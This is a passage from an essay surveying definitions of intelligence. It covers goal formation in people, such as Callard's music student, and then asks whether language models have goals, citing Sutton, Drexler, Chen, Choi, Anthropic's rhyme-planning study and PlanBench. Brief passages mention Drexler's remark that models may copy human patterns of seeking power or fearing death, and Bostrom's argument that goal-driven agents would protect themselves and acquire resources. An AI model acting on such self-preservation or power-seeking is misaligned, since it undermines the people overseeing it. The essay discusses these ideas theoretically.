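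A study published in 2008 resembles the test in which a rat's food was spoiled. Jonah Berger and Chip Heath sold yellow charity wristbands to students in one university dormitory, and a little later to students in a neighbouring dormitory with a reputation for being geeky. Roughly a third of the wearers in the first dormitory then gave up their wristbands, while few did in a dormitory further away. The wristband had not changed, but it no longer distinguished its wearers from the people next door. Those who gave it up seem to have been wearing it partly for that purpose.

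People also weigh distinctness against other goals. Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus offered travellers at San Francisco airport a choice of pens, most in one colour and a few in another. European Americans usually took the rarer colour, and East Asians the more common. But Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues later found that Japanese and American participants made similar choices once it was clear whether anyone else still had to choose. Perhaps people in both countries want the rare pen but have learned different assumptions about when taking it would be rude.

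These results favour treating distinctness as a goal, at least in adults. In the rule for expected value, distinctness becomes part of V(o), alongside staying dry and arriving on time. The planning definition can then cover what people do to be distinct, but it doesn't explain why they want to be or how much they should give up for it.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that some states come about only as by-products of doing something else. Someone who is obviously trying to impress usually fails, and nobody becomes spontaneous by following a schedule. Planning can still help indirectly. A good planner who wants her colleagues to admire her would work on a problem she cares about, but she would have to stop thinking about admiration to earn it.

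### Acts that come before the goal

A stronger form of the objection is that people may become someone in particular by teasing, refusing and choosing, and only then have a settled order of preferences. If so, they did not start with a self that wanted to be distinct, and those acts served no earlier goal.

Suppose that, before they speak, the twins value saying "cow" and saying "bow" equally, at 5 each. The rule for expected value gives them no reason to choose "bow" over "cow". They say "bow", their mother laughs, and from then on they value it at 8. The rule explains why they say "bow" again, but it doesn't explain the first "bow", which created the preference.

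A defender can reply that the twins already enjoyed trying things out, so saying "bow" was worth 6 from the start. That may be true, but without evidence it is another hidden goal added to rescue the theory. If the twins value novelty, they should get bored and move on to a new word, whereas if they value their mother's reaction, they should keep saying "bow" for as long as she reacts.

The best evidence that acts can create preferences comes from infants. In 2020 Alex Silver and colleagues published seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. Each infant chose between two toys, and later between the toy it had passed over and a new one. The infants tended to choose the new toy. The experimenters ruled out the possibility that the infants simply liked new things or had disliked the other toy from the beginning. Not choosing a toy seems to have made them like it less, at an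 age when they had little idea of themselves as individuals.

This supports the stronger form, but only for small preferences. A dislike of one toy is very different from the self that decides whether fame matters more than friendship. The psychoanalyst René Spitz made a larger claim in 1957, when he described the head-shaking "no" that appears at about 15 months as a landmark in the child's separation of self from others. This is plausible and fits the order of events. Infants tease from about eight months, but most do not recognise themselves in a mirror until they are about a year and a half or older, so they are unlikely to be teasing in order to be distinct individuals. They could still be teasing to get a laugh, so the order of events does not show that they have no goal.

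Better evidence would come from following children over several years. If children whose parents gave them more room to refuse later developed firmer and more individual preferences, and temperament did not explain the difference, that would suggest that refusing helps to form the self that ranks goals. If the preferences were already visible before the refusals began, or developed equally well in children who rarely had a chance to refuse, that would suggest that refusals only express them. The stronger form cannot be true of every goal, because newborns prefer sweet tastes before they have refused anything.

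Hegel's account partly supports each side. He thought people need recognition to become fully themselves, so the self does not come first. But the two people in his story fight because they already want recognition, which is a goal. Girard thought people copy their desires from others, so those desires also exist before the act, in someone else.

*Does Robust Agency Require a Self*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system must maintain a "self" distinct from its surroundings to act effectively when they are changing or hostile. This distinctness is a boundary, like a cell's membrane, and a creature could maintain it without ever wanting to be different from its brother. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a capable agent forms a self by teasing or refusing.

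The first "bow" is still a problem for the planning definition even if the twins already had a goal, such as having fun. Most people would count inventing a silly word as a small sign of intelligence in a five-year-old, and would give much less credit for the tenth repetition. But the boys could hardly have worked out how their mother would react the first time, and by the tenth they knew. The repetition therefore counts as more intelligent than the invention under the planning definition. A defender could say that the boys tried out several sounds in their heads and picked the funniest, but children also hit on such things by accident and quickly notice that they are funny.

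### Planning as something people learn from each other

Schmied, whose post on social agency described the school leaver, doubts that planning is a single ability. He thinks it consists of many separate behaviours that people learn from one another, largely because other people approve of them. One of his examples is a person who orders a cake a week before eating it, which could naturally be described as using a model of the world to work out that ordering now would bring cake later. Schmied likes cake too, but says he has never thought of ordering food a week ahead, because he has not learned that behaviour.

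He argues that a brain could hardly learn to order early by trial and error, since the reward comes a week later and it is hard to tell which of the week's actions earned it. Approval comes much sooner. Over thousands of years, he suggests, people who behaved in goal-directed ways tended to succeed and gain status, and others copied them. He expects that an animal as clever as a human, but with less inborn concern for approval, would get around well and meet its needs without ever learning to plan in general.

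Schmied thinks that even people who reason unusually carefully do so because they want to be smart, diligent and exceptional. If so, the wish to be a certain kind of person comes before planning and helps to produce it. Defining intelligence as planning would then describe something people learn partly to stand out or fit in.

Schmied relies on introspection rather than experiments, and says that he is uncertain and knows little about the relevant fields. A reader of the post objected that planning could spread without approval, because someone whose short plan worked better than expected would think further ahead next time. The Sokoban agent supports this objection, since it learned to plan without needing anyone's approval, though its plans covered only a single level.

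The social origin of a skill also doesn't change what the skill is. People who learn long division from teachers, partly to please them, are still dividing. We could test whether the person ordering the cake is planning by changing the consequences, as psychologists do with rats. Suppose she learns that the bakery will be shut on the day she needs the cake. If she still orders from it because ordering early is what organised people do, Schmied is right about her. If she rings another bakery, she is acting on what she expects the order to achieve, even if she learned from her friends to order cakes in advance.

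## A student learning to love music and reasoning about ends

The twins discovered by accident that they enjoyed saying "bow", but people also set out to care about something new. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music, which so far mostly bores her. If the student is reasoning when she does this, then some human final goals come partly from reasoning, and the objection's second premise is too strong.

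Most defenders of the planning definition agree with Hume that people do not reason their way to final goals, so they reply that a theory of reasoning does not have to explain those goals. If people do reason their way to some final goals, as a student learning to love music may, the reply fails for those goals, and the definition leaves out a kind of reasoning.

### Why she takes the class

Callard compares the student with a classmate who only wants a good grade. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and the classmate Brad. Brad would happily take the grade without understanding what is good about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music. If the university abolished grades halfway through the term, we would expect Brad to stop listening and Jane to carry on.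 So saying that Jane wants a good grade does not fully describe her.

The idea that Jane already wants what her music class offers does not fit her case. She may have to force herself to listen, promise herself chocolate if she keeps going, or daydream about walking into a concert hall as a music lover. Someone who already loved music would need none of this. Jane also cannot explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class.

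Callard thinks that simply adding the two descriptions together would describe a music lover who is, strangely, taking a music appreciation class. In her view, Jane acts on a single reason with "two faces". One reflects what appeals to her now, such as the grade, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. Callard calls this a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason. Jane only partly grasps the reason she will act on once she has succeeded.

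Callard distinguishes this from changing oneself to serve a value one already has. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary, where she decided that a good guest should eat the meat they had cooked, and enjoy it. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what she would gain. Liking meat was an instrumental goal, which the planning definition covers easily. But when she began a doctorate in classics, she could have said only that she hoped for a fulfilling life, because she did not yet know what was fulfilling about reading Greek.

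### Ordinary reasons that change

Katsafanas doubts that Jane needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He tried to make himself enjoy it. Running became easier, and he began to notice new pleasures, such as control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for itself. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and only the balance between them changed.

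He also points out that ordinary reasons often combine in ways other than simple addition. A skilled athlete wants opponents who are hard but not impossible to beat. He could tie his shoelaces together if he only wanted difficulty, or play against children if he only wanted to win. Nobody thinks we need a new kind of reason to explain him. It is also common to have a poor grasp of one's own goals. Jane can at least say that music seems valuable to her, and that people she respects love it.

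Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's student never seems to want the music. He finds the case less mysterious if we take seriously Callard's own remark that such people partly grasp the value they are pursuing. A student who has been moved a little by one piece of music already has some sense of its value, and that can draw her towards hearing more.

Katsafanas and Wolfson are probably right that ordinary reasons are enough. But in Katsafanas's own example, he deliberately gives himself a new final goal, which the planning definition does not explain. He started running for fresh air and a clear head, and by the end he also wanted to run for its own sake. Whether choosing such a goal well takes intelligence does not depend on how philosophers classify his reasons.

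Some of the change in Jane may come from repeated exposure rather than reasoning. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that merely seeing unfamiliar words, symbols and faces repeatedly makes people like them more. Perhaps Jane decides to take the class by reasoning, then comes to love the music by hearing it again and again. Brad hears the same symphonies, so comparing the two students would test this. If he ends up loving the music as much as she does, her effort to appreciate it made no difference.

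Jane resembles Balleine's rats, which had to eat a food while hungry to learn how good it was in that state. But a hungry rat enjoys the food at once, whereas Jane may have to learn to follow a theme through several changes of key before she hears much to enjoy. She can do this well, for instance by asking a friend what to listen for, or badly, for instance by starting with pieces that are too long.

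### Working out what a vague goal means

Many people never take a class in order to acquire a value, but nearly everyone has goals too vague to act on. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and ride there with no changes or stops. That description is enough for people to agree that somebody should build the system, but not enough for a supplier to know which parts to bid for, because nobody has finished deciding what to build. The General Problem Solver would also have needed a more definite goal before it could start.

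The traditional view is that such decisions are not deliberation. In *We deliberate on what we can do*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle claims that we deliberate about means, not ends (goals). He says a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. In *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Aristotle's own example makes it plausible that at least some of it is. A doctor whose patient is dying may have to decide whether healing means a few more weeks of life or less pain, and knowing more about drugs will not settle that.

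Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, thinks that Aristotle's view leaves room for reasoning about ends, because the phrase translated as "means" covers two things. Some means cause the end, as wearing a cloak causes warmth. Others count in themselves as achieving the end or part of it, as playing in a quartet every Thursday may be part of a good life. Wiggins says that, for Aristotle, discovering and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, disagrees with Wiggins's interpretation but still gives judgement a large role, since circumstances affect how anyone can achieve even a single highest end.

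In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as an alternative to both applying a rule and finding means. Roughly, a new end specifies an old one if whatever achieves the new end also achieves the old one, and if the new end adds relevant detail, such as who, when or how.

Suppose Jane finishes her degree wanting a good life and has two job offers. One pays well but takes up most evenings, while the other pays less and ends at five. Her goal is too vague to decide between them. She tries making it more specific by supposing that a good life for her includes time for music on most days, which favours the second job. But she also wants to support her brother through college, and the lower salary will not cover all his costs. She thinks again about what supporting him requires, and decides it means ensuring that he never has to drop out for lack of money, though he can work in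 the holidays. The second job now fits both goals, so she takes it.

Jane has not derived either goal from a higher one. The vaguer goal, "a good life", doesn't imply "time for music", since plenty of good lives have no music in them. In his 1986 dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson argues that people can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily because their other ends bear on how best to specify it. Jane judges each goal by how well it fits with the rest, and she may revise any of them, much as a scientist may revise either a theory or a doubtful measurement when they conflict.

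Jane's case partly answers Häggström, who argued that an agent can judge a new goal only by the goal it already has. His paperclip machine has one goal and nothing else to judge it by, but Jane has many goals, so she can question one while relying on the others, and question those later.

Coherence is a weak standard, though. Jane's goals would also have been coherent if she had given up music and taken the better-paid job, and few people have more coherent goals than a miser who cares only about money. To choose between coherent sets of goals, Jane needs to know how much each goal matters to her, and she learns that partly from how she felt on evenings with and without music. So her feelings still influence her goals, but she uses them as evidence and can discount a bad evening if she was just tired.

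### How much the sceptics deny

According to the opposing doctrine, which Fehige (2001) describes in *Instrumentalism*, our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends can't. Herbert Simon held this view in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He called reason "a gun for hire", which can help us reach our goals but can't determine what they should be. Nobody can infer what they should do from facts alone; at least one premise has to express a value.

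Simon's argument shows that reasoning about goals has to begin with something a person already cares about, but it leaves open whether the person's goals will change along the way. Jane started with a vague wish for a good life and a fairly rigid idea of what she owed her brother, and changed both. Simon described something similar in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he compared long-term design to oil painting. Each new patch of paint gives the painter ideas that can change the painter's goal.

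Bernard Williams's view is the harder one for Callard. According to the philosopher David Velleman, whom Clark quotes, Williams holds that something is a reason for someone to act only if it can appeal to a motive they already have or could reach by deliberating well. In Williams's example, from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams says that if no sound deliberation could lead Owen from his own motives to enlisting, he has no reason to enlist, however strongly his family feels.

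In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) concludes that her student's reasons don't fit this account, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. But unlike Owen, Jane is curious, respects people who love music, and suspects that she is missing something. Williams could count all of these as motives that give her a reason to take the class.

Williams also gives little support to anyone who wants to restrict intelligence to finding means. His broad idea of deliberation includes specification, such as working out what would make an evening entertaining when all one knows is that one wants entertainment. So although he denies that reasoning can create a motive from nothing, he allows it to do much of what Wiggins and Richardson describe.

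A defender could instead argue that Jane wanted music all along. Fehige suggests, as a first approximation, that something is dear to a person if fully representing it to herself would please her. Jane might well be pleased if she could fully imagine loving music. But after enough lessons she might also love chess, beekeeping or medieval Latin, and it would be odd to say that she already wants them all. The suggestion helps predict what she could come to care about, but it makes it harder to explain why she is working at music and has never thought about beekeeping.

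### Choices that change the values behind them

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say it is wonderful but that no human could understand why. You can't tell what being a vampire would be like for you, and becoming one would also change what you care about. Paul thinks deciding to have a first child is similar in both respects.

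To put Jane's decision into numbers, suppose that she now values an evening of tennis at 7 and an evening at a concert at 3, but that two years of listening to music would change these values to 4 and 9.

| | Tennis | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Her values now | 7 | 3 |
| Her values after two years | 4 | 9 |
| Average of the two | 5.5 | 6 |

The expected value rule favours tennis if Jane uses her present values and concerts if she uses her later ones. The average slightly favours concerts, but only because it counts both sets of values equally, which the rule does not require. Paul would add that Jane cannot know in advance that concerts will be worth 9 to her, because she has never heard music as a music lover does. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit concluded that in such cases any choice arbitrarily favours one self over the other.

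Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences will be like. This works fairly well for Jane, who is curious, but less well for people who want a child very much and have no particular interest in discovering how parenthood will change them.

Callard responds that the change does not result from one decision. Thomason, in a review also titled *Aspiration*, explains that moments when people say "let's go for it" are part of a longer, uneven process. Jane can go to one class, find a piece that she would value at 4, and buy a ticket to hear it played. She never has to jump from 3 to 9 on trust, and she can stop if she doesn't enjoy the next few concerts. This reduces Paul's problem for music, but it helps less with having a child, because people can't try parenthood for a few months and then reverse the decision.

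### Whether forming goals is a skill

A defender of the planning definition can say that Jane is planning throughout. On this view, her final goal is a good life, and the class, the concerts and the job are steps towards it. If that is right, specifying a goal is only a way of planning towards a vaguer one, and Jane's case does not refute the definition.

A planner compares outcomes by their value, but Jane could not use "a good life" to value the two jobs until she had worked out what a good life included. She could have predicted her salary, her hours and her brother's fees perfectly and still not known which job to take, because deciding that music is part of a good life is not a prediction about what an action will bring about. If the defender counts this decision as planning, the word covers much more than looking ahead, and the definition now includes part of what it was criticized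 for omitting. The reply also risks becoming empty, because we can describe almost anyone as pursuing a good life, including people who never think about it.

Showing that some people are better than others at forming goals is harder, because it seems to require agreement about which goals are good. But we can recognise some failures without that agreement. A man who wants his children both to confide in him and to fear him has conflicting goals. A woman who spends ten years trying to become a partner in a law firm, and discovers in her first week as one that she doesn't care about it, might have found this out earlier by asking a few partners about their work. People learn to avoid such mistakes, and we ordinarily call those who do sensible or wise.

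Forming goals therefore seems to be partly a skill, and a definition restricted to finding means omits it. How much it omits depends on how often people use the skill. Richardson considers the objection that only philosophers deliberate about ultimate ends, and answers it with examples. These show that such deliberation is possible, but not that it is common. Specifying more modest goals is certainly common. For example, two people planning a "nice" holiday together have to work out what would make it nice.

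### Thinking for its own sake

After a year of classes, Jane lies awake wondering why a quartet she heard that evening ended so quietly. Nothing depends on the answer, and she is not choosing what to do. The planning definition does not count her wondering as intelligence, though it looks like a clear case.

The writer Venkatesh Rao offers a definition that fits her better. In *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017), he defines intelligence as the ability to think interesting thoughts, or the capacity to enjoy thought. He complains that most definitions treat thinking as a tool, to be put away once it has done its job. A young sea squirt, for example, uses its brain to find a rock to settle on and then digests the brain. But people often think because they like to.

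On this definition, thinking needs no further goal, but enjoyment could still be its goal. Enjoyment is an outcome, and Jane may organise her evenings to get more of it. Rao calls curiosity an appetite rather than an objective because people can satisfy it for a while but never finish with it, which is also true of hunger. He also concedes that the enjoyment of thinking probably evolved because exploration is useful, just as creatures seek sex for pleasure although its function is reproduction. His proposal thus adds another non-rational source of goals to hunger and pain.

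Rao's definition fits Jane badly at the beginning of the year, when she is bored and bribes herself with chocolate while she works out how to become someone who isn't bored. Working that out may be the most intelligent thing she does all year, but it counts for little under the definition. So does the work of an accountant who loathes tax law and finds an error that everybody else missed. Rao himself says that many people who are very good at thinking don't enjoy it.

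Rao's definition does no better on Carnap's criterion of exactness. Rao defines "interesting" as whatever is enjoyable to think about, so a man who spends every afternoon happily replaying old football matches in his head would be highly intelligent. In 1982, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced a questionnaire to measure the enjoyment of effortful thinking, which they called "need for cognition". Its scores correlate only modestly with intelligence test scores, which suggests that enjoying thought and being good at it are different things.

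Enjoyment may still help explain how people become intelligent. Rao argues that a mediocre thinker who is enjoying himself will get more thinking done than a brilliant one who wants to get it over with. If he is right, Jane should learn faster in her second year than in her first, when she needed the chocolate.

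## Language models and intelligence as prediction

Jane's wondering about the quartet served no goal, except perhaps enjoyment. Language models write essays, proofs and programs, yet in the first and longest stage of their training they learn to predict text and are given no goal to achieve in the world. If that training can produce intelligence, then perhaps intelligence is the ability to predict, and planning is one thing a good predictor can do.

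### Predicting the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training uses passages that people have already written, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Programmers usually express this as a loss to be made as small as possible:

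loss = −Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The symbol tᵢ stands for the token at position i. Suppose a passage begins "The woman had toothache, so she rang the" and the next word is "dentist". A model that gives "dentist" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

This formula has a P, like the rule for expected value, but no value term V(o). A model gains as much by predicting that the woman missed her appointment as by predicting that she kept it. The formula also has no term for an action. The passage existed before training began, so the model's guess cannot change what comes next.

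When people use a language model, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Unlike in training, the model's predictions become part of the text, and people can act on it. For example, a woman might follow its directions to her dentist. If she asked for the quickest route, a likely continuation is a helpful answer, because many people who wrote answers to such questions were trying to help. The output can therefore serve a goal that isn't part of the training formula.

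### What training with reward adds

Companies usually go on to train the model with rewards. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, r, that fits their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Programmers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check instead, such as running a program to see whether it works.

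This second objective specifies an outcome. The first stage teaches a model to predict bad proofs as well as good ones, since people write both, whereas a reward for correct proofs favours the good ones. The reward also depends on the whole answer, so training can strengthen an early step that made a later one possible, even twenty lines on. A system that looks ahead should do better under such training, though the reward doesn't require looking ahead.

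### The dispute over goals

Richard Sutton doubts that prediction gives language models a goal. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and cited McCarthy's definition with approval. Patel suggested that the models' goal is to predict the next token. "That's not a goal," Sutton replied. "It doesn't change the world." He explained that the model's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive.

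This is a good description of the first stage of training. But less than a minute earlier, Sutton had described the next token as what the model should say, and therefore as a kind of action. That description better fits a model in use. Patel also pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. He thinks mathematics is a special case because it resembles ordinary planning, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

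Sutton holds that a system has a goal if understanding it in terms of its outcomes is more useful to an observer than understanding its mechanism. A language model that abandons one approach to a proof and tries another seems to have a goal in this sense. Patel gave roughly this example, but Sutton was not persuaded, because the failed attempt does not change the model's weights. His objection is more about learning than about goals. A person with severe amnesia, who will remember nothing tomorrow, can still pursue a goal today, for example by trying the back door after finding the front door locked.

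One reader argued, in a comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, that McCarthy's definition does not require the goals to be the agent's own, since we can easily imagine an intelligent servant. This seems right, and a surgeon whose hospital chooses her patients is a real example.

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), argues that high intelligence needs no goals of its own. Evolution selected whole organisms, which had to survive to reproduce, so all their abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction. Training selects weights that do well at tasks, and the system's survival does not affect its score. Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. A copy of a model can start up for one job and disappear when the job ends.

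Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. He now says explicitly that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. They also learn from human writing how people think when they want power or fear death, and may reproduce those patterns. He denies only that a drive to survive underlies everything they do, which is easier to defend than the claim the original title suggests.

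Like Bostrom, Drexler calls intelligence and goals orthogonal, but he adds that a system that only responds to requests might have no final goal. A system without one would not appear on Bostrom's graph, where every agent has a final goal. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. Drexler correctly points out that this argument applies only to systems that act on a final goal.

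Drexler argues that training with reward does not settle whether a system has goals, because teaching it to win a game is not teaching it to want to play. This is a good reason not to assume that language models crave reward. But a system may steer towards winning while it plays, even if it would never start a game. Drexler also thinks that defining intelligence as success at goals is too narrow, because writing an insightful answer to a question is clearly intelligent. But the person asking wanted an insightful answer, so this looks more like the intelligence of a servant, who works towards someone else's goal, than like intelligence without a goal.

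In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry attributes some of the confusion to the word "goal", which covers both an animal's lasting drives and the narrow targets that people set for a machine. A language model stays idle until someone prompts it, whereas a person's toothache hurts whether or not anyone asks about it.

Boudry's distinction concerns where a goal comes from and how long it lasts, so a system can still have a goal briefly. Suppose someone asks a language model to repair a program, and software it was relying on turns out to be missing. If the model finds a replacement or writes the missing part itself, it has passed the test of closing off a route. The repaired program is then a goal in the same sense as the school leaver's place at college, though only until the job is done.

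### Prediction as a rival definition

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?* by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, presents AI systems as increasingly powerful predictors. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI became general when programmers began training models to predict sequences of every kind, without a particular task in mind. Such a model can also learn a new task from the text it is given, with no change to its weights, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of tasks. He even sees a principled case for dating general AI to the 1940s, when the first machines learned to predict sequences, although they could do very little. On this view, AI has advanced since then by getting better at prediction.

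Prediction might require more than a good memory for phrases. For example, a model might have to predict whether "early" or "late" comes next in "Her appointment was at nine, and the 8.20 bus took 35 minutes, so she arrived five minutes". It helps to add 35 minutes to 8.20. A model will predict the endings of all such sentences better if it learns some arithmetic, and it will predict conversations better if it learns what people tend to want.

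Agüera y Arcas also makes the reverse claim, that each narrow task contains the general one. He thinks that if a lift had a microphone and a powerful enough neural network, trained only to take people to the right floor, the network would end up containing a language model. He bases this on findings that networks trained for different purposes develop similar internal representations. Those findings are weak support for such a broad claim, since two networks may represent pictures of dogs in similar ways without either being able to discuss them. The lift example is also untested, and most passengers say little that would teach the network about subjects such as philosophy.

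Chen agrees that prediction is a simple and testable basis for a definition. Many intelligence tests ask people to continue a series of numbers or shapes. But a definition based only on prediction leaves out what people do with their forecasts. Chen imagines two people who both foresee rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence is accuracy of prediction, they are equally intelligent, and so is a weather-forecasting system that is right as often. An agent that cared only about accurate predictions might do best to sit in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens.

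Chen therefore requires an intelligent system to predict the future accurately and also be able "to benefit from that prediction". In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses while they are cheap and later makes a fortune renting them out. They predict the harvest equally well, but the second person is better at benefiting from the prediction.

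### How "benefit" brings goals back

Chen divides the ability to benefit into thinking of possible actions and judging how good a situation is. These supply the actions and values in the rule for expected value, and prediction supplies the probabilities. Chen also writes that an intelligent subject must be motivated to gain benefits and must choose the action that leads to the better state, which is very close to the planning definition.

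The two definitions differ mainly over quick reactions. Chen distinguishes spontaneous prediction, in which someone works through possibilities without an immediate prompt, from reactive prediction, such as seeing a truck coming and jumping aside. Reactive prediction relies on recognising a pattern, with no time for reasoning or revision. It could cover the canoeist's strokes in the rapids, which the planning definition leaves out, but only if we count that trained response as a prediction.

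Chen's definition also describes EVR well. He could say what each action would lead to, so he had kept much of his ability to predict, but he no longer benefited from it. He would count as being as intelligent as ever under a definition based on prediction alone.

It is hard to decide what counts as a benefit. Chen allows that this depends partly on the person's desires, and that it can include benefits to someone else, such as a family. But then the definition takes the goal as given, just as the planning definition does. A man who correctly predicts how to humiliate his brother, and enjoys doing it, has benefited by his own standards. Whether he has been intelligent depends on whether we think intelligence includes choosing what to want, which is the question behind the objection from the origin of goals.

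Chen also weakens the link between the two requirements by saying that someone who predicts badly but thinks of many possible actions can still be highly intelligent. This is plausible for an inventor who tries fifty things and notices which one works, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires benefits to come from accurate predictions.

Chen concludes that current AI agents don't meet the definition because they lack spontaneous prediction and any concept of their own benefit. Chen gives no test results to support this, but does describe a useful test in which a system has to dry laundry in a simulated world. The experimenters test its predictions by asking it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in. They measure how wet the clothes are at the end to see whether it used those predictions. A language model could pass this test without caring about dry clothes,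 if someone told it that the aim was to dry them.

### A measure without goals

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to leave goals out altogether. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce from different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely helps describe the other. C(S) is the length of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data. A system scores highly if it can produce many independent outputs and its full description is short.

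Choi illustrates the formula with multiplication. A machine can store every answer in a table, or it can store the single-digit products and the rule for carrying. With logarithms to base 2, Choi's estimates of length give roughly the following densities.

| System | Length in bits | Problems it can answer | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of single-digit products | 700 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Table of 100 × 100 products | 70,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
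| Rule, for two-digit numbers | 800 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| Rule, for 100-digit numbers | 800 | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

The table's density falls as it grows, while the rule's density rises without limit because the rule never gets longer. Choi says the table memorises and the rule knows. Choi also classes language models and human brains as systems that know, because each has a fixed description and an open-ended range of outputs.

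Density gives a very low score to the giant lookup table that Block imagined. Choi considers a table with one reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so its density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, however clever its replies sound. Legg and Hutter's formula would not penalise the table for its size.

But the measure also does not depend on whether the answers are right. Suppose somebody changes the multiplication rule to add one to every product. The new rule is always wrong, but it is barely longer than the old one and produces as many different outputs, so its density is almost the same. Choi accepts this and calls such a system a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser, though most people would call it useless at multiplication.

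To judge whether a system does a task well, Choi has to specify what counts as correct in that domain. The rules of arithmetic determine this exactly, but for translation or summarising a human judge has to decide. A standard of correctness plays the same role as the tester's reward in Legg and Hutter's formula, though it is not quite a goal of the system's own. So we can measure how varied a system's abilities are without mentioning goals, but not how good they are.

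Choi's account of how such systems work also includes a goal. The systems apply one rule repeatedly, and the rule has to detect when "the goal has been reached". In a language model, this happens when the token that marks the end of a text becomes likely. This is a very weak sense of "goal", since a model that produces a page of aimless text will end it in the same way.

### Evidence that language models plan

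A model trained to predict the next token does not necessarily consider only that token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The researchers expected to find that the model improvised until the last word and then picked a rhyme.

The researchers identified features, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to particular words or ideas. In one test the first line ended with "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line about hunger ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended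 in "green" and no longer rhymed. Over a sample of poems, adding a word's feature made the line end in that word about 70 per cent of the time.

Like the experiment in which Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's routes, this one is convincing because changing the internal target changed the steps that led to it. Two candidate words were active at once, so the model may also have compared them, though the researchers did not show how it chose between them. A plan for one line of verse is short, but it is enough to refute the idea that a system trained to predict the next token can never look beyond that token.

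Block-stacking problems test longer plans. In PlanBench, a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model receives a starting arrangement of blocks and a goal, and must produce a sequence of moves. A separate program checks whether the moves would work.

| Model | Year of test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2022 | about 1% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 35% |
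| o1-preview | 2024 | 97.8% |

In the same group's tests, 78 per cent of 50 human volunteers produced a working plan. Model performance improved greatly with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with rewards to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, in effect letting it try out moves in writing first.

A high score does not prove that a system plans, since Chapman's Blockhead copied stacks without any search. The researchers therefore disguised the problems by giving the actions and conditions misleading names without changing the structure. Such renaming does not affect a conventional planning program. But o1-preview's score fell to 52.8 per cent, so part of its success had depended on familiar wording. It solved about 24 per cent of the undisguised problems that needed at least twenty moves.

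Later models have closed more of the gap. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave newer models tasks from several planning domains and found that GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. All the language models did worse when the researchers disguised the names, but by less than in earlier tests. GPT-3's training data already included plenty about stacking blocks, so knowledge of the subject does not explain the improvement since 2022.

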